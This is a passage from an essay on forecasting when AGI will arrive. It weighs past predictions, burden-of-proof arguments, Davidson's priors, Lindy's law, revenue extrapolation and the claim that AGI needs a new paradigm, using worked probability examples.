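Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for a benchmark of AI research tasks, but too low for simple computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and hacking challenges (62% against 82%). These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd expected for 2026, so it was possible to foresee the progress that surprised him.

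AI researchers did reasonably well over a longer period too. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and judged them "just right" overall, although AI was writing high school essays earlier than they had predicted and still couldn't fold laundry, which they had expected by then. The same profession was wrong by almost three decades about the Millennium problems, so being right on average about 32 milestones doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI.

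### Abilities once said to be out of reach

Some skeptics made a bolder kind of claim, that a certain type of system could never do a certain thing however much it improved.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that chess programs were still worse than amateurs and that strong players rely on a sense of the whole position, which no list of rules could capture. A program beat him at chess two years later, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years after that. Dreyfus maintained that his remark about amateurs described the programs of the day and was not a prediction. He did much better than Simon and Minsky on the larger question of what rules could capture, since researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as explicit rules and failed. Today's systems learn from examples instead, so his objection to rules mostly doesn't apply to them.

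Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering what would happen to the object.

LeCun's more general argument, from 2023, was about long answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

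P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. LeCun thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. In practice, models can notice mistakes, especially when they run a program and see it fail. They now complete software tasks that take people a week, so the argument was wrong about long tasks.

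Another of LeCun's comparisons has held up. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and no self-driving system has learned from nearly so little practice. The comparison is about how efficiently machines learn, so progress on mathematics and code does not refute it.

In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". As a forecast of what the systems would be able to do, this was badly wrong. He also complained that larger models remained unreliable and lacked real comprehension, and he still does, now focusing on their robustness in new situations. Marcus argued for combining neural networks with software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. The recent proofs partly support him, because Lean is that kind of software, though neural networks did much of the searching for them.

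The phrase "stochastic parrots", which a group of researchers introduced in 2021, is harder to judge as a prediction. It expresses the idea that language models stitch words together without grasping their meaning. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The joke works against anyone who took the phrase to mean that models could only repeat what they had read. But someone who meant only that models don't understand their words can accept the proof and keep that opinion, because it doesn't imply that a model would fail at any particular task.

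### Why a good record on benchmarks may not carry over to AGI

Accurate benchmark forecasts are evidence about the date of AGI only if benchmarks track progress toward AGI, and the forecasters' record gives some reason to doubt that they do. The people who underestimated test scores were mostly right to expect little change in jobs. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, participants also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated most other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

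This has two possible explanations. AI may already be able to do much more work than employers have given it, in which case the economic effects are delayed. Or the tests may leave out much of what a job requires. A forecaster who correctly predicted both the test scores and the small economic effects could believe either explanation.

*AI 2027* does fairly well on its authors' own measures but much worse against the data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that the scenario predicted AI would complete tasks 111 and 114 times longer than those the two companies' models complete at 80% success. The gap is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at the current rate, though critics dispute the comparison.

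Revenue is better evidence for the optimists than test scores, because companies can train a model for a test, but customers pay for work they find useful. Superforecasters underestimated revenue too. Still, a company could earn far more than $100 billion a year from AI that writes code and answers questions but cannot learn a new job. Someone could therefore predict revenue correctly and be wrong about AGI by many years.

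## Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof depends on the default expectation. If the default is a long wait, people who forecast AGI soon have to supply the evidence, but if the default is AGI soon, skeptics have to say what will stop it. Over the past ten years, many people who follow AI have come to think that the burden has moved from the optimists to the skeptics.

### From 2016 to 2025

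In 2016 even a modest forecast needed a long defense. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argued for at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036. He meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His argument ran to 8,500 words, by the count of Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board.

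Karnofsky's main evidence came from long discussions with a few young researchers, including Dario Amodei. They had listed the big unsolved problems in AI, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky accepted that such an extreme claim faced "a reasonably high burden of argumentation". But he argued that a third revolution of this size was not unthinkable, since two had happened in the past 10,000 years, and he found no solid justification for a probability below 10%.

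By 2021 Karnofsky was asking how heavy the burden of proof should be. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he tries to work out what people mean when they call a forecast too wild to believe. He thinks they usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. If a founder says a startup will be the next Google, the comparison is with the huge number of startups that never came close. Each comparison supplies a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

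The comparison with other centuries had troubled Karnofsky most. He gave a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, largely because of AI. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the prior for any one of them being the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky argued for about 1 in 1,000, because technology has been accumulating quickly for only a small part of human history. Raising that to 15% requires evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that strong is possible, for example a positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 200.

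The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the AI Karnofsky had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year. He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, but he admitted that the steadiness of the last 200 years made him especially skeptical of forecasts that such AI would arrive by 2036. That steadiness is still a decent reason for doubt, since AI has had little effect on GDP so far.

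He also distrusted any rule that rejects all claims of this type. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and the rule would lead them to reject a true claim.

"Short" and "long" timelines now refer to shorter periods than they once did. Toner (2025) recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that "short timelines" once meant a real chance of very advanced AI within ten or twenty years, while people who disagreed saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. By 2025, forecasts from company leaders and well-known skeptics mostly fell between three and twenty years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines, and his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

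Some of Toner's readers thought she was describing her own circles. One had recently heard a room of computational physicists laugh at the idea that AI might soon replace them. Another said that Toner had the burden of proof backwards, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. These readers have a point, because a change of opinion among forecasters should shift the burden only if they had good reasons for it. In 2025 those reasons were still fairly thin, since most of the evidence about unfamiliar games, open mathematical problems and faster AI research came the following year.

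### A prior from the history of AI research

Karnofsky's 2021 post relied partly on Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which tries to calculate a prior for AGI itself. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks when this person should expect AGI.

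The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts as if one success and one failure had already happened. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

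But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Davidson therefore uses a more general formula:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the first year, and n is the number of failed years since. The larger v is, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly sets v to 1. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

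To estimate the chance of AGI in the first year of research, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken. These included technologies that whole scientific fields had set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. After 64 years without AGI, the best guess for the next year falls to 1 in 364 (300 + 64), which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

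Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting trials, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, the 4% becomes 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems, the 4% becomes 15%. Davidson combined these versions, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

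A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, and called the method useless. The answer does depend mostly on N, a judgment about how hard AGI looked in advance, but the formula shows that past failures should matter little to someone who expected a long project. With N at 300, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. According to Davidson, someone can put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

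These figures need updating. Davidson said in the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that his 8% would fall to about 4% if 2028 ended without AGI. The method also ignores what AI can do. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Now it probably makes them too low, because the person in isolation doesn't know that AI has settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for a century.

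### Alexander's argument and Lindy's law

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the burden of proof on the skeptics. He agreed with them that every exponential eventually flattens, but argued that forecasters keep expecting this too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would stall. The Wharton team's curve for METR's time horizons also flattened too early.

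Some trends do flatten. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody was willing to pay for a better one. But a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this by understanding what drove the trend.

Alexander therefore argues that skeptics who claim to understand what drives AI progress should produce a model and explain where existing ones, such as the AI Futures Model, go wrong. Those who regard the progress as a mystery should use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something whose cause is unknown will, at the median, last about as long again as it already has.

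The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes his reasoning. Gott's visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history, so he assumed that he had arrived at a random point in its life. For a trend that has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total, the argument goes like this:

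1. If we come across the trend at a random moment, the fraction of its life already past, T/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t. That is the same as T/L being greater than T/(T + t).
3. The chance that a random fraction is greater than T/(T + t) is 1 − T/(T + t).

This simplifies to

P(ends within t more years) = t / (T + t)

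By this formula, something that has lasted T years has a 50% chance of lasting at least T more. Gott gave the Berlin Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. Alexander dates the era of scaling, in which companies have improved AI by using more computation and data, from 2019. That trend has lasted seven years, so the formula gives a chance of 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, that it ends within two more.

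### Where the rule breaks down

Caves found a gap in the derivation. The first step describes trends whose total length is fixed, but we know only a trend's age. Inferring its length from its age requires a prior over possible lengths, and Gott's rule follows only if that prior favors no particular time scale. Usually we have some idea of the time scale. For example, the rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150, though we know how long people tend to live.

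The philosopher Toby Ord is more favorable to the rule in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). He shows that it can hold even when something has the same chance of ending every year, as long as we don't know what that chance is. The longer the thing survives, the more likely it is that the chance was small. Ord concludes that the rule can give a good first estimate when we know little else, but may become less accurate than other methods as we learn more.

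Even as a first estimate, 22% is uncertain because it depends on an assumed exponent. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) describes lifetimes with a Pareto distribution, in which something that has lasted T years has a chance of surviving t more years equal to T/(T + t) raised to some power c. The usual form of Lindy's law has c equal to 1, which gives a 22% chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years. If c is 2, the chance is 40%, and if c is one half, it is 12%. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

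The start date matters even more. The table applies the usual form of the rule from four reasonable start dates.

| Trend starts with | Age in 2026 | Chance it changes within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 58% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| The faster progress since 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |
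| Anthropic's doubled pace since October 2025 | about 1 year | 67% | 9% |

Alexander says we should measure a trend's age from when it last changed shape, which favors the later dates. A skeptic could therefore accept Lindy's law and still expect the current pace to change within two years. But that change could be a further acceleration, which would not help the skeptic's case.

People don't start asking about AI trends at random moments. Far more people think about AI now than in 2019, and they do so because of the trend. Gott, by contrast, could plausibly say that his trip to Berlin had nothing to do with the Wall's age. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* calculated that if the number of people interested in AGI's date grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the median such person lives only one doubling before then. This argument shouldn't move anyone's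 timeline much, but its assumption about observers is at least as realistic as Gott's and gives a very different answer.

The most serious problem with Lindy's law is that skeptics can use it too. AI researchers have failed to build AGI for 70 years. If we treat that failure as the trend, the chance that it ends within the next five years is 5/75, or 7%. If we treat scaling since 2019 as the trend, the chance that it continues for at least five more years is 7/12, or 58%. Earlier calculations from METR's time horizons suggested that five more years of that trend would be enough for AGI. If so, the two answers contradict each other. To choose between them, we need the kind of knowledge about AI that the law was meant to make unnecessary.

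The choice Alexander offers also leaves out skeptics who agree that the trend will probably continue but deny that it measures progress toward AGI. He is right, however, about the people he was answering. "All exponentials flatten" is equally true of trends that have decades left, so it can't be used to predict when this one will flatten.

### Trends without an explanation

Some skeptics reject extrapolation as a default. They often quote the physicist David Deutsch, who said in a TED talk that anyone who forecasts a trend without a good account of its cause is telling you "a wizard did it". He meant an account that is hard to vary, one whose details can't be changed freely to fit whatever happens. On this view, a chart of AI progress is no evidence about the future until someone explains why the line goes up and will keep going up.

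Deutsch asks too much in requiring forecasts to rest on an explanation. People correctly predicted sunrises for thousands of years before anyone could explain them. A forecast that progress will soon slow also needs a cause as much as a forecast that it won't. And AI progress has a partial explanation. Test scores rise as companies train models with more computing power and data and researchers find better methods. But nobody has a theory of why this produces particular abilities, or of how much more it would take to produce AGI. Deutsch's objection is therefore much stronger against the last step of the argument, from test scores to AGI, than against the claim that scores will keep rising next year.

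Skeptics have a stronger case when they can identify what will stop a trend. For example, a driver who has gone 100 meters toward a wall and is now ten meters from it shouldn't expect to go another 100.

In May 2026 optimists argued that revenue is harder to dismiss as hype than share prices are, and that very long timelines would require its growth to slow dramatically. They said anyone who expects such a slowdown should have to explain why. Skeptics replied by extrapolating the growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion. At that pace it would reach $9 trillion after three more years and $2.7 quadrillion after six, 24 times today's world economy. The world economy would have to grow by about 70% a year until 2032 just to match that revenue, compared with its normal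 3% or 4%.

Rapid growth can be extrapolated for companies outside AI too. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's grew by about 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, it would be larger than today's American economy in about 60 years, but nobody takes this as a sign that it will invent AGI.

One optimist replied that Lindy's law would extend a three-year trend by only about three years, so it doesn't support forecasts for 2050. That is fair, but the rule still predicts badly. It gives a three-year trend a one-in-three chance of lasting six more years, and so gives Anthropic a one-in-three chance of earning 24 times today's world output. We know the true chance is practically zero because we know how big the economy is.

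Over shorter periods the extrapolation has done surprisingly well. One of the skeptics offered bets that Anthropic's annualized revenue would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on June 1, 2027, roughly the levels the trend predicted. By early May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion. It had grown about 50% in a month, while staying on the three-year trend required only about 17%. According to Todd, the largest AI company had about $65 billion in annualized revenue in September. If that company was Anthropic, it was still close to the three-year trend, though growing much more slowly than in April, and its revenue would have to nearly double by the end of December for the skeptic to lose the first bet.

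The skeptics were right that such growth can't continue for six years, but we can't infer from this when it will stop. A leaked internal projection had put Anthropic's revenue at around $150 billion in 2029. On the figures above, its annualized revenue would pass that around the middle of 2027 even if it kept growing only at the slower rate seen from May to September.

Revenue on this scale does little to show whether AGI is near, because a very useful tool that couldn't learn a new job might earn as much. Larger revenue would be more informative. One participant in the debate estimated that the world spends about $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and guessed that AI is worth six times what customers pay for it. On those figures, AI that replaced all knowledge work would earn about $6 trillion a year. In September the largest AI company's revenue was about 1% of that.

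### Two priors and one body of evidence

A court needs a burden of proof because it has to rule for one side even when the evidence is inconclusive. Forecasters can instead give a probability, such as 3% or 40%, and inconclusive evidence leaves them near their prior.

The rule for combining a prior with evidence is easiest to use with odds. The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

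Two invented people, Carla and Dev, are estimating the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. Carla starts at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, because of the 70 years of failure so far. Dev starts at 30%, or 3 to 7, because he thinks the recent growth in research and computing power matters more than all the earlier decades. Both then agree that the progress since 2024 is six times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 as if it doesn't. Carla's odds become 6 to 24, which is 20%, and Dev's become 18 to 7, which is 72%.

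| Evidence is likelier if AGI comes by 2031 by a factor of | Carla, starting at 4% | Dev, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 46% |
| 6 | 20% | 72% |
| 30 | 56% | 93% |

In the middle row, Carla thinks AGI by 2031 is unlikely and Dev thinks it is likely, though they agree on the facts and on what the facts show. If they argue about who has the burden of proof, they are arguing about their priors. To reach 50%, Carla needs evidence that multiplies her odds by 24, while Dev needs a factor of only 2.3. It would be more useful for them to discuss whether 70 years of mostly small-scale research should count for as much as Carla thinks.

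Carla also can't refuse to give a number just because Dev hasn't proved his case. A government that makes no plans for AGI is acting as if the chance were very small, but Carla's own estimate after seeing the evidence is one in five. Dev can't rely on a lack of proof either. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that being unable to prove a probability is very low is no reason to think it is reasonably high.

The same arithmetic shows what someone with a long timeline has to believe. Lindy's law, applied to the 70 years without AGI, gives a 10/80 chance of AGI within the next ten years, or odds of 1 to 7. From that rather skeptical starting point, evidence seven times as likely if AGI arrives in that period as if it doesn't is enough to raise the chance to 50% and bring the median to 2036. Anyone who starts there and still has a long timeline must think that all of AI's recent progress is weaker evidence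 than that. This is hard to defend if the tests measure what AGI needs, because such steep progress would be surprising if AGI were still decades away. It is much easier to defend if the tests leave out something essential, since scores could then rise just as fast whether or not AGI is near.

### Doubts about speed but not direction

Williams, writing in November 2026, starts from much the same prior as Carla. He thinks extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In his view, it is extraordinary to claim that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years, because that would be the largest and fastest change in human history.

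But he thinks a responsible skeptic must also accept what AI can already do, which rules out familiar positions such as the idea that models are fancy autocomplete and confident predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall. The best skeptical arguments he knows show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly than the optimists expect, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually. They don't show that the optimists are wrong about where AI is heading. Williams adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so skeptics must accept that the optimists could also be right about the speed, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

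This skepticism is more defensible than the kind Alexander was answering, and it makes the disagreement one of dates and degrees. The dates can still be far apart. Herbert Simon was arguably right about the direction in 1965, but if AGI arrives in 2045, his forecast for 1985 will have been sixty years too early. Someone who agrees with Williams could reasonably have a median forecast of 2031 or 2045. Which is better depends on what current systems still lack and how long it will take to supply it.

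## What an obstacle must show to justify a long timeline

Skeptics who accept that AI is improving quickly usually point to something it still can't do. Such a gap may be a good reason to expect AGI later than the trends suggest, but its existence alone doesn't tell us how much later. To support a long timeline, with a median after 2036, an obstacle has to meet five conditions:

1. AGI requires the missing ability.
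2. Current systems really lack it.
3. The gap is not already closing.
4. Neither more scaling nor a workaround will close it.
5. Finding a fix and putting it to use will take many years.

Each condition rules out a different kind of obstacle. Robots' trouble with folding laundry fails the first, because folding laundry isn't cognitive work. LeCun's claim that a model trained on text would never know what happens to an object on a moving table failed the second within about a year. A low score fails the third if it has doubled in the past six months. Language models' unreliable arithmetic fails the fourth, because a model can write and run a short program, much as people use calculators.

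Skeptics often take the fifth condition for granted. METR's trend reaches tasks of a working year in May 2028, so someone who would otherwise expect AGI in that month needs an obstacle that adds more than eight years to justify a long timeline. Researchers also work on several problems at once. If everything else AGI needs will be ready in 2029 and one missing ability will take five years, until 2031, that ability delays AGI by only two years. Four missing abilities that each take five years would also delay AGI only until about 2031, unless researchers have to develop them one after another.

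### A real obstacle that soon fell

In 2023, long chains of reasoning were an obstacle. AGI requires them, and the chatbots of the time often made mistakes partway through problems with many steps. A skeptic could have cited LeCun's argument about accumulating errors and made a reasonable case that this obstacle met the first four conditions.

Language models couldn't reason at length in 2023, but fixing this took less than two years. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models and released the first, o1, in late 2024. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* traces the enthusiasm for short timelines in early 2025 to o1 and its successor, o3. Anyone who had decided in 2023 that this limitation put AGI decades away would have overestimated how long it would last.

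### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

The most general obstacle skeptics name is that language models can never become AGI, so AGI requires a new paradigm. A new paradigm here means a change of method as large as the arrival of deep learning or of the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models use.

LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that people form compact abstractions from a few examples, whereas language models mostly store a vast number of special cases. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the related possibility that a model trained on existing human concepts can't form new ones from raw data.

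Many researchers share the doubt. AAAI (2025), a professional association for AI research, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field. On the question about AGI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. About two-thirds of the 475 worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may describe a smaller, self-selected group. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body.

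Of the respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which follow explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. That view looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report named weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world.

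The 76% figure is evidence for the fourth condition but almost none for the fifth, because AAAI didn't ask when a better approach might arrive. Someone could doubt that current approaches will reach AGI and still expect a better one by 2031. "Unlikely" is also vague, since one respondent might use it for a 5% chance and another for a 30% chance.

It is just as unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were at most a few months old when AAAI ran its survey, and today's agents also keep notes, run programs and divide work among many copies. *Position* (2026) accepts that scaling a single model brings diminishing returns and proposes systems of agents as a way around this. Such workarounds can matter a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on unfamiliar games only with the help of better software. If AGI turns out to be a language model with a good memory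 system attached, people will argue about whether that is a new paradigm. The 76% could then be right by their own definition of a current approach, even if AGI came soon.

### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander supposes that the skeptics are right about language models and asks how long the next paradigm would take. He applies Lindy's law to the time since the last big advance. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within three years and 50% within nine. Deep learning is about 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years.

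Turning a discovery into AGI would still take time, so the table adds different development times to Alexander's calculation, starting from the end of 2026. It assumes that AGI certainly needs the advance and that nobody has made it yet.

| Advance needed | Years from discovery to AGI | AGI by end of 2031 | AGI by end of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 0 | 36% | 53% | 2035 |
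| As large as the transformer | 2 | 25% | 47% | 2037 |
| As large as the transformer | 5 | 0% | 36% | 2040 |
| As large as deep learning | 0 | 24% | 38% | 2042 |
| As large as deep learning | 2 | 16% | 33% | 2044 |
| As large as deep learning | 5 | 0% | 24% | 2047 |

So Alexander's own rule implies a long timeline for anyone who is certain that AGI needs a new paradigm and allows two years to develop it. But he was answering people who conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about, and a 16–25% chance of AGI within five years is a good answer to them.

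The estimate may still be too high. Lindy's law gives the chance of some advance as large as the transformer, but AGI may need a particular one. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the 25% chance within three years falls to roughly 13%. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap between multilayer neural networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010.

On the other hand, the landmarks since 2010 have come much closer together. Alexander points out that although ideas may get harder to find, fields also attract more researchers, and AI research has grown faster than almost any science before it. AI also now does some of the research, so a language model that could never become AGI might still help people discover what could. He therefore thinks the next advance will probably come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

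He also expects the time from discovery to use to be short. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have enormous data centers. This argument is convincing if the new method runs well on the same chips, which specialize in the arithmetic of neural networks. LeCun's proposed alternative probably would, because it is still deep learning, but a method based mostly on explicit rules might not. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about software, much of which developers have tuned for today's models. A different kind of AI would have its own bottlenecks. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that some tools carry over anyway, as cloud-computing software did when deep learning became widespread. Existing data centers therefore probably shorten the wait to less than five years without eliminating it.

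Alexander's boldest claim is that companies won't seriously pursue a new paradigm until scaling stops working, and will then need only a few months to find one among the proposals they already have. Something like this happened in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off, and reasoning models restored fast progress. But one success doesn't show that the next replacement will be ready when companies need it. *From AGI to ASI* warns that forecasts beyond a paradigm shift are nearly uninformative, because nobody knows how much computation, energy or data the new method will need. That uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a decades-long timeline as it is to doubt Alexander's prediction that progress would continue at the same rate.

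### Bouchard's case against AGI by 2032

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance well below 0.1%. Most of the post argues that language models are far from AGI and that scaling won't get them there. It says that the models do badly as agents, that benchmarks test only what software can grade, and that businesses have gained little from using the models.

Bouchard wrote this in October 2025, and some of it no longer holds. Bouchard expected models to fail when asked for a new scientific discovery or given a video game they had never seen. Within a year, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Astra was learning unfamiliar games faster than most people. These gaps failed the third condition. Bouchard had said significant improvement in the weak areas would be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

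Other parts of the case depend on how AGI is defined. Bouchard's definition requires AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that this bar is too high, since less efficient AI could still automate all human labor. If he is right, the gap in efficiency does not meet the first condition. Whether an AI can learn a job without being that efficient is a separate and difficult question.

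The most useful part of the debate concerns the fifth condition. Bouchard thinks that even if someone discovered the right paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to produce AGI within seven years. Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, but he finds Bouchard's claim far too confident. He recalls that in 2018 modern language models were the subject of a paper or two and the best AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test, but seven years later AI was solving olympiad problems.

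Bouchard answers that those seven years didn't produce AGI, so they show that a lot of progress is possible in that time, but not that it would be enough to reach AGI. Bouchard also gives slower examples. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network's weights, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. LeCun said in 2024 that his research plan, published in 2022, would need at least another decade and probably much more.

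Byrnes objects that these examples are measured from too early a point. The right idea may already have been in obscure papers for decades, in which case what matters is the time from its first impressive results to AGI. He adds that researchers can be too pessimistic about their own work. Wilbur Wright once guessed that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later.

Each of them chose examples that fit, so the examples can't settle how long a new paradigm usually takes, but they do show that 0.1% is far too low. Bouchard concedes that the doubt about seven years rests on intuition, and calls the chance that someone has already found the right idea basically unknowable. If that chance is only 10%, the chance of getting from the idea to AGI by 2032 would have to be below 1% for the total to stay below 0.1%. Nothing in the post supports a number that low. Language models would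 also need almost no chance of becoming AGI themselves. Byrnes says he wouldn't have bothered to object to a figure below 20%. That is a defensible estimate for someone sure that language models are a dead end, and it is close to what Lindy's law gives with two years of development.

### Multiplying many requirements

Another way to reach a very low probability is to list everything AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had succeeded.

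| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
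| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" multiplies the probabilities of the steps it considers necessary and gets 0.4%. It defines its target as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person. AI that could do all cognitive work but cost more than a person would not count. Without the steps on running costs, robots and mass production, the same numbers give about 9%. Those three steps account for most of the improbability, but they fail the first condition because AGI as people usually discuss it is cognitive and doesn't require them.

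Readers also objected to the method. One said that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and that cheap AI and mass production of chips obviously go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are strongly correlated but said they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the AI already works and is cheap, and would be much lower without that assumption. Their reply is correct, because the probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. But the later probabilities are hard to estimate well.

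Suppose AGI needs five advances by a certain date, and there is a 40% chance that AI research is in a fast period and a 60% chance that it is in a slow one. In a fast period, each advance has a 90% chance of arriving in time. In a slow one, each has a 20% chance. Each advance then has a 48% chance overall, but each success is evidence of a fast period, so it makes the next success more likely.

| Advance | Chance considered alone | Chance if the earlier ones arrived |
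|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 48% |
| Second | 48% | 73% |
| Third | 48% | 85% |
| Fourth | 48% | 89% |
| Fifth | 48% | 90% |
| All five | 2.5% | 24% |

Someone who knows the rule but raises the later estimates too little will get an answer between 2.5% and 24%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a famous example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

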